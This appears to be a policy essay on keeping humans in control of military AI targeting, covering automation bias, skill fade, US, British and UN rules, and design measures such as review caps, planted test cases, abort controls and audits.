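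Trusting an aid too little can also do harm. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. An analyst who saw one embarrassing error and then overruled the 99% accurate aid in every disagreement would bring final accuracy down to 90%. Whether analysts should defer to the aid or overrule it depends on how accurate it is at the moment, which is hard to learn in a war.

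### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may be out of practice when expert control is needed. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of monitors relies on skills from the days of manual work, which later operators won't have had the chance to learn. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

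Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, even when they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this carries over to military work, an operator might still steer a drone well by hand after years of automation but be slower to notice that its navigation was wrong.

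People's skill at searching images may also decline when they use AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients, or a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop. There seems to be no comparable public study of imagery analysts.

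Loss of skill also makes automation bias more likely. In the nine-country survey, the people who were worst at the task followed the algorithm most often, and the cadets, who were better at it, followed wrong advice less often. An analyst who joins a unit after it has installed the launcher detector may check 244 flagged vehicles a day without ever searching the 10,000 they came from. That analyst sees very little ordinary traffic, so has less to compare a suspicious truck with when the detector is wrong.

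## Rules and design measures meant to keep humans in control

The most specific rules on human control apply to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Software that recommends targets to a person usually falls under broader principles for military AI and under ordinary purchasing rules, which are vaguer about what the person must do.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from January 2023, covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways,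 according to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. A Phalanx crew can exercise judgement by deciding when to switch the gun on, and a drone pilot by choosing a particular truck to strike. Some flexibility is sensible, since a rule strict enough for attacks on a city street would forbid most missile defence. But outsiders can't tell what level of judgement the Pentagon considers appropriate in practice. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, and the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which ones had gone through that review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

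The 2023 version doesn't require the senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as the weapons attack equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an adversary might trigger accidents by manipulating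 hastily fielded systems.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. Bloomberg News saw the text, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move people from in the loop to on the loop, the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues liked least in 1951. The chapter doesn't authorise anything by itself, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them.

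Some limits used to come from suppliers' contracts. Early in 2026 the Pentagon began to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Trump's June memorandum goes further and requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block a system that troops depend on. A commander in battle can reasonably want that assurance, but it means that the limits on use have to come from the law and the government's own rules.

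### Britain reconsiders who picks the target

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares the standards that allied militaries use. The table adds the phrase that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had adopted by 2025.

| Source | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
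| British directive JSP 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Military AI in general |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Military AI in general |
| UN expert group | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Autonomous weapons |

All four depend on the word "appropriate", and none of the phrases sets a minimum time or amount of evidence for a decision.

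British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. In February 2026 the ministry began to review its rules because it considered them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. By June, officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", Semafor reported. Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, said a human might have to be taken out of the decision in exceptional circumstances.

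The argument about adversaries is strong where the enemy imposes the deadline and weak where the attacker chooses it.

A new government has since taken office, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that it has strengthened the commitment to military AI. The official wording has hardly changed. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Britain could stop requiring a person to select each target and still use that phrase, because choosing a class of target and an area is also a form of involvement.

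### The Red Cross position and the treaty talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that directly target people. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. The restrictions the committee has recommended since 2021 include limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, as well as a requirement for human supervision.

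The ban would probably cover the quadcopters that a Ukrainian unit reportedly tested near Bakhmut, since they seem to have attacked soldiers. It might not cover the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. If investigators are right that the drone was looking for propane tanks, its target was an object, and the people it killed were bystanders. The limit on area would matter more in that case, because an apartment building stood next to the petrol station.

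Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on such weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group had earlier replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase allows for closer control in a town than at sea, but it doesn't specify who decides what each context requires.

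The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

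Support for a treaty is much wider than that result suggests. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Campaigners have named the General Assembly as an alternative forum. It can act by majority vote, but a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join it.

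Definitions cause some of the delay. In 2018 China supported a ban but, according to Hepworth and colleagues, defined the banned weapons by criteria that no plausible system would meet. A state could sign a treaty with such a definition without giving up anything.

### Software that only advises

Gospel, Lavender and the Maven Smart System fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. The law of armed conflict and general principles like NATO's still apply to the attack, but the special reviews for autonomous weapons do not cover a target list that software compiled at a headquarters.

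In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities" for Britain's Asgard programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of finding and striking targets. The ministry's promise of human involvement applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so a tool that only recommends targets to an officer falls under the more general rules in JSP 936.

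CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American directive should cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons. Its definition of an autonomous weapon would include "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that assigns targets to a fleet of drones and orders the attack, but not Maven as officers use it now, because they approve the strikes. The same analysis says that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This test is far broader and could include a program that forecasts the weather for a bombing raid. A workable middle course would be to cover software that nominates or ranks targets.

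Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Senator Gallego's questions about friendly fire covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons, so at least one senator wants the new directive to address such recommendations. Trump's memorandum already requires all AI in national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. That requirement also covers advisory software, but agencies still have to work out what it means for a reviewer with a queue of target nominations.

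#### What the buyers have to specify

The Pentagon buys most such software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, which delivers it in small, frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an invented AI project and a conventional software project through the planning stage. They judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for AI's particular needs at each point where a programme office must produce a document or make a decision.

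One paper found that controls for human oversight exist but are scattered across supplemental documents, and that the core instructions offices follow do not include them. It lists 20 documents as relevant to a project, and the five written specifically for AI are all supplemental. It also found that guidance was weak or absent on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance, the problem Maven's users faced in snow.

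Lugo and Davis examined documents, so they can't tell how often real offices overlook these controls. A careful office could find them all, but one in a hurry could buy a targeting tool with detailed cybersecurity requirements and none for how much time a reviewer must have to look at each target. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with the controls in the standard paperwork.

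### Helping reviewers catch errors

Several design measures could make a human check more effective, though there is little direct evidence from military targeting for any of them.

To counter automation bias, software can hide its answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This requires the reviewer to examine every case properly. Participants in the experiments with simulated strikes and aircraft pictures also answered first, and many still changed their answers to follow bad advice, so the measure doesn't stop people from deferring to a machine. Its main benefit is that it shows where the reviewer and the software disagree.

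If the earlier aid is right 99% of the time and the analyst 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 108 of 1,000 cases, including nine of the aid's ten errors. A second analyst could investigate only these disagreements. At ten minutes each, that would take 18 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000 cases. The method fails if reviewers see only flagged vehicles, because they then already know the software's answer, so the queue must also include some unflagged vehicles.

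Supervisors can also plant test cases, such as false nominations that a careful reviewer should reject. These counter the habit of approving everything and measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airport scanners already insert fictional weapons into images of real bags for a similar purpose. Laboratory studies suggest that planted targets, known as probe trials, can make people less likely to miss rare targets.

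If one item in 20 is a test, reviewers have about 5% more work, but the results take time to become informative. A reviewer who catches 18 of 30 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%, so a unit would need to pool results or wait months. The software must also remove every planted target before the list reaches anyone who can order a strike.

A cap on reviews per person is meant to prevent rushing. If each review takes ten minutes and reviewers should be busy for no more than 70% of an eight-hour shift, each person can do 33 a day. Reviewing the 244 flagged vehicles in the launcher example within a day would then take eight people, and with fewer, some vehicles would have to wait. The studies of overloaded operators support some limit, but they don't show that a cap improves decisions about targets. A reviewer could also still rush through all 33 in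 half an hour, so a cap needs to be combined with a minimum standard of evidence, such as a recent image from a second source.

### Limits on the weapon and a way to stop it

Limits on area, duration and target type give an autonomous weapon fewer chances to make mistakes. They require planning beforehand but take no time during the attack. In the earlier example, a ten-minute search was far less likely than a two-hour one to end in an attack on a civilian truck. Such limits also reduce the number of real targets the weapon finds. The long record of ship defences, which work at short range against a narrow class of objects, is the best practical evidence for these limits.

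An area limit works only if the weapon can accurately determine its position. TecnoAndroid mentions a Ukrainian drone that hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, possibly because Russian jamming had disrupted its navigation. A limit on target type likewise depends on the accuracy of the classifier that applies it. If the software misclassifies a farm lorry as a military truck, a rule that allows attacks only on military trucks will not protect the driver.

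An abort control lets the pilot call off an attack if circumstances change after the decision to strike, such as when a bus pulls up beside the target. If a drone covers its last kilometre at 25 m/s and a portable jammer cuts the pilot's link 300 m from the target, the pilot can abort during the first 28 seconds but not during the last 12.

Designers have to choose what an attack drone does when it loses its link to the operator. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap jammer, but if it continues, nobody can stop it. A compromise is to let it continue only when a person has already picked the specific target and the area was clear when the link failed. The drone then acts without human control for a few seconds rather than for an entire target search.

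People also have to use the control promptly. On the Gettysburg, the order to halt took almost five minutes. Crews therefore need to practise aborting and to know in advance who may give the order.

### Records and audits

A system can automatically record what the reviewer saw and did: the image and its date, the software's score, the model version, how long the page was open and what the reviewer decided. This takes the reviewer almost no time. The record lets investigators find out why an error happened, though it doesn't prevent the first one. The Vincennes's recordings, for example, showed that reports of a dive were false. In the Minab case, a record of this kind would show whether reviewers saw a recent image of the school, and for how long.

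Records also make audits possible. An independent team thoroughly investigates a random sample of nominations to find errors that the ordinary check misses. Spending half an hour on each of 300 nominations takes 150 hours, or about a week for four people. If the team finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

Finding targets that the software missed is much harder. The launcher detector missed five launchers among the 9,756 vehicles it did not flag, and a random sample of 300 of those vehicles would usually include none of the five.

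Auditors also need independent evidence and definitions. Auditors who used the same loose definition of a Hamas operative would have confirmed Lavender's mistakes, and auditors of the American target list could have missed the school in Minab if they had relied on the main database.

Auditing a target list before a campaign can remove bad targets from it. An audit after the campaign is easier to schedule in wartime, but it can only improve the next list, which does not help the people harmed by the use of the first.

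### Control of each action or command of the whole

Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control is the wrong thing to demand. Drawing on earlier studies, they list four elements that most versions of it share: operators with training and clear information, a way for them to intervene and enough time to use it, a reliable and well-tested system, and someone accountable throughout the system's life. The dispute is mainly about intervention. Direct intervention needs a link that an enemy can jam and takes time that a crew may not have. Hepworth and colleagues also see little point in building an autonomous system and then denying it autonomy.

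Their alternative, "meaningful human command", borrows from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts by itself within them. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who had compared such instructions to the directives patients leave for future medical care.

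This describes some existing arrangements well. For example, a captain who switches on a ship's gun already commands it in this sense. The proposal also puts responsibility on the officer who sets the limits, and that officer often has more influence over how many people die than the person who clicks "approve".

The main objection to relying on command alone is that a sound instruction doesn't correct individual mistakes. Suppose a commander properly authorises attacks on rocket launchers, and the software picks 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them wrongly. With no further check, all 50 are attacked. If a ten-minute check catches 90% of the errors, as in the earlier illustration, five remain. If a 20-second check catches 20%, 40 remain. Giving up control of each action therefore lets through many more errors where the checks are good, but far fewer where they are a formality.

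The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than it looks. A lieutenant ordered to destroy launchers can notice that one of the targets is a tractor and guess that the commander wouldn't want it hit. Hepworth and colleagues include a table, based on earlier work, of which principles of mission command apply to machines. Mutual trust is marked "no", while shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative are marked "yes and no". They suggest that a commander can instead develop confidence in a machine from its past behaviour, but that is a poor guide when the terrain or the enemy changes.

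An army can rely on command, with narrow limits, for missile defence and for drones that lose their link, and still require a person to check each target when the attacker can wait. Commanders also need accurate information about errors. A commander who accepts a risk of one wrong target in 100 but never orders an audit can't know whether the real figure is one in ten.
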